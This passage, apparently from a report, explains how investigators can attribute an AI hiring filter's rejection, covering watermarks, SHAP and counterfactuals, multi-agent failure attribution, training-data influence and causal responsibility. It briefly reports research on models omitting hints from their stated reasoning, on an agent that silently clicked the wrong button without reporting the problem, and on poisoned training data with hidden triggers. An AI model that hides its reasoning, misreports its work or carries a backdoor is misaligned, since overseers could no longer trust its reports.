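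Detectors also miss watermarks. If the letter had only 60 tokens and the same proportion were green, z would be 2.3 and the letter would pass as unmarked. Watermarks are also harder to detect in formulaic writing, because the model has few chances to choose a green word over an equally good red one. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that detection requires a long enough passage to survive, so a thorough rewrite can defeat it.

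An absent watermark therefore does not prove that a person wrote the letter. It is useful evidence only if the vendor can show that the agent marks everything it writes and that the detector works on letters of this length. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the agent's unedited letters, a missing watermark is about 20 times as likely if a person wrote the letter as if the agent did. Even then, a recruiter might have rewritten the agent's draft.

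Even when a watermark is present, it indicates only that a model using that key probably wrote much of the letter. A recruiter could still have told the agent to mention family commitments.

### Which inputs drove it

In the earlier replay, the filter gave an applicant 72 against a pass mark of 75. An investigator who wants to know how much each part of her application contributed can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features of the application are the team and the score is the winnings. (The same formula can divide responsibility among people and companies.) A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could join:

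φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i, and n is the number of features. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have a reference application's values.

Suppose the filter uses only experience and career breaks. The applicant has eight years' experience and a break, while the reference application has two years and no break.

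| Experience | Career break | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No | 60 |
| 2 years | Yes | 50 |
| 8 years | No | 78 |
| 8 years | Yes | 72 |

Adding the break first lowers the score by 10, and adding it after the experience lowers it by 6, so its Shapley value is the average, −8. Experience adds 22 or 18 depending on the order, so its Shapley value is +20. The two values sum to 12, the difference between the reference score and hers.

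But removing the break from her application raises the score by 6 points, not 8. If the pass mark had been 79, an investigator who added 8 to her score of 72 would have wrongly concluded that she would have got an interview without the break. The choice of reference application matters even more. If the reference also had a career break, the break's Shapley value would be zero, so a vendor that chooses the reference can hide the penalty from the explanation.

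Calculating exact Shapley values for 30 features would require scoring more than a billion combinations. SHAP, introduced in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, scores them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The result depends on how LIME alters the copies and measures closeness.

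A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant might learn that she would have passed without the career break, or that she would have passed with one more year of experience. Both statements can be true, and a vendor that would rather not discuss career breaks can report only the one about experience.

### When explanations conflict

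These methods often disagree about which features mattered. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed said they had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86 per cent of responses to the paper's online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

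*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could reduce confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) identifies a deeper problem with SHAP and similar methods. The theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the full difference from the reference, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores. Whatever score such a method gives a feature, a flexible enough model can have that score and still respond in any way to small changes in the feature. For example, experience can have a SHAP value of zero both in a filter that rewards an extra year and in one that penalises it. An investigator who sees only the SHAP value may do no better than guessing which filter produced it. The theorem shows that this can happen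 but not how often, and the problem does not arise for a filter that is just a weighted sum.

If the filter runs on a language model, the investigator could ask it why the score was 72, but the reply is generated text, not a record of how the model calculated the score. Researchers test such accounts by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers.

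Researchers disagree about how to score these tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7 per cent with one classifier and 82.6 per cent with another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model's account can suggest what to test, but it is weak evidence of why the applicant failed.

### Which agent failed

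Errors are harder to attribute when several agents pass work to one another. The employer might replace the filter with three agents: one extracts facts from the CV, another compares them with the job description and the last writes a recommendation. If the first agent records two years of parental leave as a dismissal, the second might rate the applicant as unreliable and the third might strongly recommend rejection. The recommendation would look like the worst mistake, although the first error was in the extraction. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in web-browsing agents, where one wrong click can lead to a series of conspicuous failed attempts to recover.

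Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the field its standard definition of the mistake to look for. An error by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τ′ is the run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and Z is 1 for a failed run. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive error step. That rule is convenient for debugging but questionable for accountability, because the writing agent's developer may also be responsible if that agent was supposed to check the recommendation against the CV.

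An example in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how the search works. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two top-ten lists at step 16, and the system gave a wrong total at step 19. The retrieved table was correct, but the comparison left out the film *Demon Slayer*, so the decisive error occurred at step 16.

To measure how well software can do this, Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. Each marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels as uncertain, and the group discussed those until everyone agreed.

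Giving a language model the whole log at once worked best for naming the right agent, which it did in 53.5 per cent of cases, but did worse than random guessing at naming the right step. Showing the model one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but was right in only 14.2 per cent of cases.

Later methods mostly trace how information passed between steps before choosing a culprit. Besides Deng and colleagues, they include Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, and Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*. Their best results on Who&When are much higher:

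| Source | Language model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The comparison is rough, partly because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues did not. The figures for Liao and colleagues combine their results on the benchmark's two parts. Even the best method identifies the wrong step almost half the time. Long runs are harder. On another benchmark, whose runs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 23.6 per cent of cases and came within five steps in 36.2 per cent.

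### Benchmarks that flatter the judge

Some newer benchmarks produce much higher scores. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures. Each was made by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed, which gives the labels a firmer causal basis than expert opinion. Deng and colleagues named the right step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300.

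But planted errors can leave clues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that read each step separately, so it could not check one step against another. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 per cent of them. In that system, planting the error had stopped the agent from recording its reasoning in later steps. Language models trained on the labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning.

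On a benchmark that mixed planted and natural failures, a similar classifier found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones. An investigator of a real rejection faces natural errors, so a vendor's score on planted ones is weak evidence of how well its tool would work in that investigation. A tool can also find some errors from their position alone, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy as the gain over a method that uses only position.

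*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered the expert label uncertain in 14. In some of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, with a separate mistake in each. In another, a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Blaming either agent alone would be wrong. If two companies had supplied the agents, a single label would also have left out one company's share of the responsibility. For another benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement between experts before they discussed their labels. Agreement was 0.72 on the component at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

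### What needs a rerun

Reading a log or an explanation cannot settle whether the career break or the misread CV caused the rejection, but each finding suggests what to change in a rerun:

| Finding | What the investigator may conclude | Rerun that would test the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's log contains the letter | The agent returned that text | Repeat the request without the recruiter's instructions |
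| The letter has a valid signature | The file has not changed since the key holder signed it | None until someone finds the original request |
| The letter has a watermark | A model using that key probably wrote much of it | None until someone finds the original request |
| SHAP or LIME ranks the career break highest | The break is worth testing first | Score the application without the break |
| A counterfactual explanation names the break | Removing it reverses the decision, if the filter really scored that version | Score the changed application again to check |
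| The model's own account cites her experience | Experience is worth testing | Change only her experience |
| A language model blames the extracting agent | That agent's step is worth inspecting first | Correct the step and let the other agents continue |

Rerunning a team of agents is harder than rerunning a filter. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for this, because messages alone are not enough to restore a run. They ran the tasks again and saved the system's state at every step. They then corrected a suspected mistake and let the agents continue, three times for each correction. Of 171 corrections on Who&When tasks, 27 rescued the run in at least two of the three attempts. Another 31 counted as refuted, because the agents followed the correction but made little or no progress. The result was inconclusive for 105, often because the agents did not carry out the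 correction.

A rerun can also mislead if it does not restore everything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at a 5 per cent failure rate and in 20 at a 20 per cent rate. The saved states had left out the system's place in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An investigator should therefore first rerun the system with nothing changed and compare the result with the original. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not measure how often the problem would change an agent's decision.

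Exact replay may be impossible if a model runs on another company's servers. The investigator can then run the original and corrected versions many times each. If the three hiring agents reject the applicant in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns, but in only 3 of 20 when the parental leave is recorded correctly, the misreading very probably caused the rejection. The rerun has to start before any action that the mistake led to. If the record is corrected only after the agents have sent the rejection letter, the rerun doesn't show what they would have done without the mistake.

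Ma and colleagues found that more than one correction may fix the same failed run. Either recording the leave correctly or making the writing agent check the CV might get the applicant an interview.

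## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training

Rerunning a hiring filter can show that it marked an applicant down for her career break, but not how it came to penalise breaks. The penalty probably arose during training, and several companies may each have done part of that training. In the hiring case, the model company pretrained the model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text. The vendor then fine-tuned the model on records of past hires. The vendor or the employer might later adapt the filter again, perhaps using recruiters' corrections. An investigator who can trace the penalty to one stage knows which company to question first.

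Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training data contributed to a model's behaviour. Methods such as SHAP instead relate a score to the contents of the application. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) describe finding the data that most influenced an output as a "fundamental open problem".

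### Influence functions

The simplest version of the problem is the leave-one-out question. What would the filter have made of this applicant if the vendor had left out one hiring record and trained it again? A vendor with 50,000 records would have to retrain the filter 50,000 times to answer this for every record. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the formula as:

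I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training record and z′ is the applicant's case.
- L is the loss, which measures how far the model is from the right answer. For a wrongly rejected applicant, the right answer is an interview.
- ∇L is the gradient. For each parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), it gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradients change as the parameters change, averaged over all the training data. It describes the curvature of the loss.
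- H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves them a long way.
- The raised T means that the last step multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which gives a single number.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the record's pull on the parameters, calculates how the parameters would shift without the record, and converts that shift into a change in the model's loss for the applicant. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive it by changing the record's weight very slightly and extrapolating linearly to full removal, which means dividing by n when there are n training records.

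In a toy filter, the approximation is closer when there are more records. Suppose the filter gives everyone the same score of 65, the average of four past ratings of 50, 60, 70 and 80. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the last record is 65 − 80, or −15. The formula predicts that removing this record would change the score by −15/4, to 61.25, while the actual new score would be 60, the average of the other three. With 100 records and the same average, removing a rating of 80 would change the score by a predicted −0.150 and an actual −0.152.

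In the version above, a positive result means the record helped, because the model would be further from the right answer without it. Zhu and Cangelosi put a minus sign in front, so in their version a positive result means the record did harm. An investigator who confused the two versions would blame the records that helped.

### Why the estimates are unreliable for large networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, where the surface curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train large networks that far, and the surface often curves downwards in some directions. Researchers usually correct for this by adding a constant to the Hessian, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that this shifts the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would also have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate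 it.

Estimates of how training examples affect a model's behaviour can be poor even for small networks. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) tested a new method on a network with about 110,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Its estimates matched or beat those of the best existing methods, yet their correlation with the true effect of removing single examples was only 0.022, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.49 when the method predicted how the network would behave after training on random subsets of the data.

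Part of the difficulty is that the leave-one-out effect is unstable. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) summarises research in which attributions varied with a network's random starting point and other randomness in training. It also cites evidence that data seen early or late in training has an outsized effect. Removing one hiring record from 50,000 may easily change a model less than retraining it on the same data.

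Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training records that influence functions identify are relevant to the behaviour being traced. They trained language models with and without every example of a grammatical pattern or a fact, to confirm where each model had learned it. They then tested whether three versions of the method could find the removed examples. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Earlier work they review found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. A hiring record might therefore score highly for a rejected applicant with a career break because both people were nurses, rather than because both had taken time off.

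### The effect of a whole stage

Companies usually divide training by stage, so an investigator may care more about stages than about single records. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage as the finished model's performance minus what it would have been if training had skipped that stage's updates:

τ(S) = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ)

Here x is a test case, such as one application, and θ is the finished model's parameters. The parameters θ₋ₛ are those the model would have had if training had skipped only the updates in stage S. The function γ measures performance, for example as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A positive effect means the stage improved performance, and a negative one means it made performance worse.

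Finding θ₋ₛ exactly can require retraining. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect without it:

1. For each update in the stage, they take the difference between the model's state just before and just after it. The state includes the parameters and the momentum, a fading total of recent gradients that helps to steer the next update.
2. They carry this difference forward through every later step of training, using wₖ₊₁ = Mₖwₖ. Here wₖ is the difference at step k, and the matrix Mₖ combines that step's learning rate (the size of its adjustments), momentum, weight decay (a gentle pull of the parameters towards zero) and the curvature of the loss.
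3. At the end of training, they multiply what remains of the difference by the gradient of γ, which turns a change in the parameters into a change in performance on x.
4. They add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

The first two steps do not depend on the test case, so an investigator who has completed them once can quickly check thousands of applications.

The second step is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter, trained without momentum or weight decay. Each later training step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If an update raised the parameter by 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, then after ten steps the difference shrinks to 0.17 when the curvature is 1 and grows to 1.30 when it is −1.

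### Why early stages are hard to attribute

This estimate uses the curvature along the path that training actually took. Without the stage, training would have followed a different path, and the estimate gets worse as the two paths move apart. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

|τ − τ̂| ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛ(K − s))

τ̂ is the estimate, D is the total size of the stage's updates, and η is now the highest learning rate. Λ measures how unstable training is, K − s is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, and L depends mainly on how sharply the loss and the performance measure curve. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential part is about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end, but about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before it. The actual error may be far smaller than this limit.

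The model company's pretraining came first and probably changed the parameters most, so the guarantee is weakest for that stage. The method will therefore tend to produce firmer evidence about the vendor than about the model company, regardless of which was at fault.

Later training can also blur the effects of earlier training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that added text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI at different points in pretraining. Late additions changed the resulting models most. The pattern was less clear after the further training that turns such models into assistants. At that stage, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 13.2 per cent with text about well-behaved AI added throughout pretraining and 15.2 per cent with it added only in the last 1 per cent.

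### Tests against retraining

Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates of a training stage's effect by retraining the model without that stage and measuring what changed. They began with small networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. In one test they inserted a single image of a digit the network had never encountered, in another they mislabelled five batches of images, and in a third they rotated the images by 45 and then 90 degrees in later stages. The average correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.9456.

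They then trained larger models in three stages on different data. The correlations varied much more:

| Data | What the model had to judge | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Whether the person is blonde | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Whether the comment is toxic | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam | Whether the heart is enlarged | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

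The CelebA results fit the theory that later stages are easier to attribute, but the X-ray results do not, because their last stage has the lowest correlation. Zhang and colleagues also adapted an older method, designed for single examples, to stages. It did almost as well as their own method on MNIST and slightly better on the first X-ray stage. Their own method did better in the other eight cases in the table.

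A high correlation also does not guarantee that an estimate has the right sign. Suppose a stage's true effects on three applicants are −1, 0 and +1, and the estimates are +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is perfect, but the estimates wrongly suggest that the stage helped all three. This matters if someone uses a negative score as evidence against a company.

Zhang and colleagues tested the signs of the scores more directly in another experiment. They divided the comment model's training into ten stages and estimated how much each had taught it to associate toxicity with mentions of religion. The association weakened when they retrained the model without the three stages with the highest positive scores, and strengthened when they left out only the two with negative scores. Such scores are probably best used to identify stages of training worth changing.

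### Scattered faults and missing records

Harmful data may be spread across more than one stage. Zhang and colleagues tested this with poisoned images, which teach a model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden mark appears. The scores clearly separated poisoned batches from clean ones when each batch contained only one kind of image, but they no longer separated good batches from bad ones when every batch contained both.

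Biased hiring records would probably resemble the second case, because decisions against people with career breaks would be scattered through the vendor's data. An investigator could still estimate the effect of the whole fine-tuning stage, but would struggle to identify which part of it was responsible. Zhang and colleagues suggest attributing behaviour to individual training examples in such cases, although those estimates are often poor too.

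The method also requires a complete record of training, including the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates) and the settings at each step. Ordinary technical documentation is unlikely to contain all this. Saving it made training small image models take three to six times as long, but it added only 10 to 20 per cent to the time needed to fine-tune small add-on parts of language models. If a company has kept only occasional snapshots, the investigator has to reconstruct the steps between them.

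Nobody has shown that the method works on models as large as those behind current products. The largest language model in the runtime tests had 410 million parameters, of which the researchers trained fewer than a million. They describe the method's use on large models as an open question.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues' formulas describe an older type of optimizer, while most developers now use one called AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a mismatch worsens estimates of the effects of single training examples. For GPT-2, a small language model, formulas that matched AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate. For the larger Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at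 the highest.

### Building the trace into training

Developers can also prepare for attribution while they train a model, for example by teaching it to identify which training dataset an answer draws on. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each dataset a label and trained models to add the right label to an answer whenever a developer switched on a debugging mode. They fine-tuned two models of about eight billion parameters on four datasets, then trained them further on a fifth by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

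On new questions, the two models named the right dataset 95.9 and 95.7 per cent of the time on average. A separate small classifier that read the finished answers did slightly better, at 98.0 and 98.6 per cent. But the built-in labels stayed accurate when the researchers limited answers to a single letter, which left very little text for text-comparison methods to use.

A vendor could use this approach to label each customer's hiring records. It would have to add the labels during training, because adding them to a finished model requires retraining it. Mo and colleagues have not shown that the approach works with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could train a model to give false labels.

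The tests also counted a label as correct if it named the dataset that the question resembled or came from. The researchers did not test whether the model would have answered differently without that dataset, so the results do not show that the dataset was responsible for the answer. A filter could therefore label a score "records from customer 7" because the application resembles those of that customer's applicants, even if removing the records would leave the score unchanged.

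Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, describes software that saves a compressed gradient for each training example during training, along with the example's source file and row. An investigator can later ask which rows, from which files, most influenced a score. The software added 2.6 per cent to training time on a model with about one billion parameters, compared with 10.7 per cent for the best version of an existing tool. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3 and 27.0 per cent.

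Attribution that needs fewer computing resources is not necessarily more accurate. Traceprop matched the existing tool's accuracy on a very small model, but when Nautiyal fine-tuned a language model with 160 million parameters, both tools' results were indistinguishable from noise. He explains that a pretrained model's behaviour depends on its pretraining and barely on any one fine-tuning example. The vendor's filter is also a fine-tuned language model, so the same problem could well arise there. Traceprop also did no better at finding mislabelled examples than ranking examples by gradient size.

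The results were more encouraging for whole sources. On a benchmark for identifying which of several source tables mattered most, Traceprop scored 63 per cent on data about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, compared with 47 per cent for a simpler method. Its lead was only four or five percentage points on two lending datasets, and it showed no benefit on a bank marketing dataset.

Traceprop can export its results as a report for Article 26 of the AI Act. But that article covers the deployer's logs, and the employer in the hiring case, which did not train the filter, has no such data to export. The report would be more useful to the vendor as evidence of where its training data came from.

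### Provenance and influence

The provenance of a piece of data is who produced it, when and how. Its influence is the difference it made to the model. The vendor may be able to prove that a batch of hiring records came from a customer whose managers avoided people with career breaks, but this does not prove that the batch caused the filter to penalise breaks.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, separated the two experimentally. They trained a small model that makes predictions from tables of data, using 5,000 artificial tasks, and recorded exactly how they generated each one. Some tasks contained a planted shortcut, a misleading correlation that a model might learn to rely on. The researchers then removed the tasks that an attribution method ranked highest and retrained the model.

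Influence functions identified tasks that affected the model's accuracy. Removing the 5 per cent of tasks ranked most influential lowered its accuracy score by 0.013, compared with an average of 0.002 when the same number were removed at random. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

TracIn was the best method for finding tasks with the right history, but influence functions were better at finding the tasks with the most effect. When the researchers looked for the source of errors involving shortcuts, shortcut tasks appeared in TracIn's top 5 per cent at 1.81 times their normal frequency, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. Removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered the score by 0.030 more than removing shortcut tasks at random, compared with 0.023 for TracIn. These differences are small and come from one small model and artificial data,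 but they show that provenance can't simply be used as a measure of influence.

Redundancy is one reason the two can differ. If two customers supplied equally biased records, removing either set might change nothing because the filter would learn the same penalty from the other. Each customer could then truthfully say that its data made no difference, just as either of the two hiring filters would have rejected the applicant without the other. An investigator should therefore also test removing both sets together.

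Companies can also manipulate attribution. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that when several organisations train one model without sharing their data, one of them could inflate its measured contribution without making the model less accurate. The scores could then credit or blame the wrong organisation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that a company can also try several attribution methods and publish only the one that suits it. The parties to a dispute should therefore agree on the method before anyone calculates a score, and someone other than the companies under investigation should run it.

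### A negative score for the vendor's stage

Suppose that fine-tuning was the last stage of the hiring filter's training. Nobody then has to estimate its effect, because the model without that stage is simply the model company's original. If the original can score applications at all, the vendor can give it the same instructions and the same CV, with and without the career break:

| | With the break | Without the break | Penalty for the break |
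|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's original | 74 | 77 | 3 |
| After the vendor's fine-tuning | 72 | 78 | 6 |
| Effect of fine-tuning | −2 | +1 | 3 more |

The vendor's fine-tuning lowered this applicant's filter score by 2. The comparison with the altered CV is more informative, because it shows that fine-tuning doubled the penalty for career breaks. Half the penalty was already in the model company's model, so that company also has something to explain.

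The original model would have given her 74, still below the pass mark of 75, so the 2-point drop doesn't show that fine-tuning is why she missed the interview. Nor does it show that the hiring records were at fault, since a training stage combines data with settings such as the learning rate. Only retraining on unbiased records with the same settings could separate the effect of the records from that of the settings.

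Nor is a negative score proof of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect choices that other people made about collecting and labelling data. A customer might have supplied the biased records and insisted that the vendor use them. The vendor's own test results are much better evidence against it, because they show that it knew about the penalty and told no one. (Turning a causal contribution into a degree of blame is a task for causal models.)

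A positive score would not clear the vendor either. If the original model had deducted ten points for a career break and the vendor's fine-tuning had reduced the deduction to six, the fine-tuning would have helped the applicant, but the vendor would still have sold a filter that it knew penalised breaks.

If someone adapted the filter again after the vendor's fine-tuning, going back to the original model would remove both stages. To isolate the fine-tuning's effect, the investigator would need either an estimate or a new training run that applies the later adaptation directly to the original model. Fine-tuning and adaptation usually cost far less than pretraining, so the investigator should normally ask for the new run and use estimates to decide which stages to leave out first.

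## Dividing responsibility with causal models

Tests can establish that a vendor's fine-tuning lowered a job applicant's score and that the employer's higher pass mark also counted against her, but not how much each company should answer for the rejection. Causal models offer a way to calculate this. An analyst writes down how the decision came about, works out what would have happened if each party had acted differently, and gives each party a number for its degree of responsibility.

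### A model of one rejection

The structural causal models used to test fairness, which are sets of equations, can also describe a single rejection. In this version of the hiring case, raw scores run from 0 to 1, and an applicant passes if her score is at least equal to the pass mark. She would have scored 0.62 on the model company's original model, but the vendor's fine-tuning lowered this to 0.57. The employer meanwhile raised the mark from 0.55 to 0.60. Let F be 1 if the vendor fine-tunes the model and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if the employer raises the mark and 0 if it doesn't:

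score = 0.62 − 0.05F

mark = 0.55 + 0.05M

rejected = 1 if score < mark, and 0 otherwise

To find out what would have happened if the employer had left the mark alone, the analyst sets M to 0, leaves everything else as it was and recalculates. The mark is then 0.55, so the applicant passes with 0.57. The equations run in one direction only, so overturning the rejection would not change the mark.

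*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) distinguishes the variables that a model explains from background conditions that the modeler takes for granted, such as the oxygen in a model of a forest fire. Background conditions cannot count as causes. If a model of the hiring case has no variable for the recruiter, she therefore cannot count as a cause of anything in it.

### What counts as an actual cause

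Under the simple counterfactual test, neither of two events counts as a cause if either alone would have been enough, as with the two hiring filters. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire.

The definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl lets the analyst alter other facts before applying the test. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

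- both of them happened;
- under some altered circumstances, the outcome would have depended on the event;
- the event contains nothing superfluous (dropping a match is a cause of the fire, but dropping a match and sneezing is not).

If there had been no lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause by the same reasoning.

Another rule limits which circumstances the analyst may alter. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's throw is not a cause because his rock never hit the bottle, even though it would have broken it a moment later. The same applies when an employer runs two hiring filters in sequence and the second scores only applicants who pass the first. If the first filter rejects an applicant, it is the cause, even if the second would have rejected her too. Under Thompson's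 amended test, both filters seem to count as causes.

The model captures this distinction only if it has a variable for whether the second filter ever scored her. Halpern compares this to evidence in a murder trial about which side the bullet entered from. In the hiring case, the evidence would come from the decision log.

Lawyers have a similar test, NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes two types of case that he thinks a later version of Halpern's definition gets wrong, and he prefers a counterfactual version of NESS.

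### From causes to degrees

An event either is an actual cause or isn't, so the definition alone cannot divide anything. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a scale:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the event is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

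Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1,001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501.

These degrees do not have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. They total 6 for the six voters in the close election and 11/6 for the voters in the 11–0 election. A degree of 1 means that a person could have prevented the outcome alone, and several people can be in that position at once.

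Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". He suggests that in some settings responsibility should fall faster as k grows, for example as 1/2ᵏ, or that some changes should carry more weight than others. Psychologists have found some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly in line with the formula, but later work suggests that they also consider how many ways an act could have been decisive.

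### Small changes and large changes

In the model above, fine-tuning cost the applicant 0.05 and the employer raised the mark by 0.05. Suppose instead that fine-tuning had lowered her score to 0.53 and the employer had raised the mark to 0.65. The table shows her score against the pass mark in every combination:

| | Neither change | Fine-tuning only | Higher mark only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
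| Small changes | 0.62 against 0.55: passes | 0.57 against 0.55: passes | 0.62 against 0.60: passes | 0.57 against 0.60: rejected |
| Large changes | 0.62 against 0.55: passes | 0.53 against 0.55: rejected | 0.62 against 0.65: rejected | 0.53 against 0.65: rejected |

With the small changes, either company could have prevented the applicant's rejection by not making its change. Nothing else would have had to be different, so each company has degree 1. With the large changes, either company's change alone was enough to reject her. The vendor's fine-tuning determines the outcome only if the employer restores the old mark, so k is 1 and the vendor's degree is 1/2. The employer's degree is also 1/2.

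A company's degree of responsibility measures how close it was to being decisive. The companies' degrees fall when they do more damage because each company's large change makes the other's redundant.

The Shapley value, which averages a party's contribution over every order in which the parties could act, instead gives each company 1/2 in both cases. The company that acts second causes the rejection when the changes are small, and the company that acts first causes it when they are large, so each company is decisive in one of the two orders either way. The shares add up to 1, but they are the same whether the harm needed both companies or either would have caused it alone.

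This distinction would matter to a regulator deciding what to order. With the small changes, it could protect applicants like this one by having either company correct its decision. With the large changes, ordering the vendor to remove the penalty would not help her unless the employer also lowered the mark.

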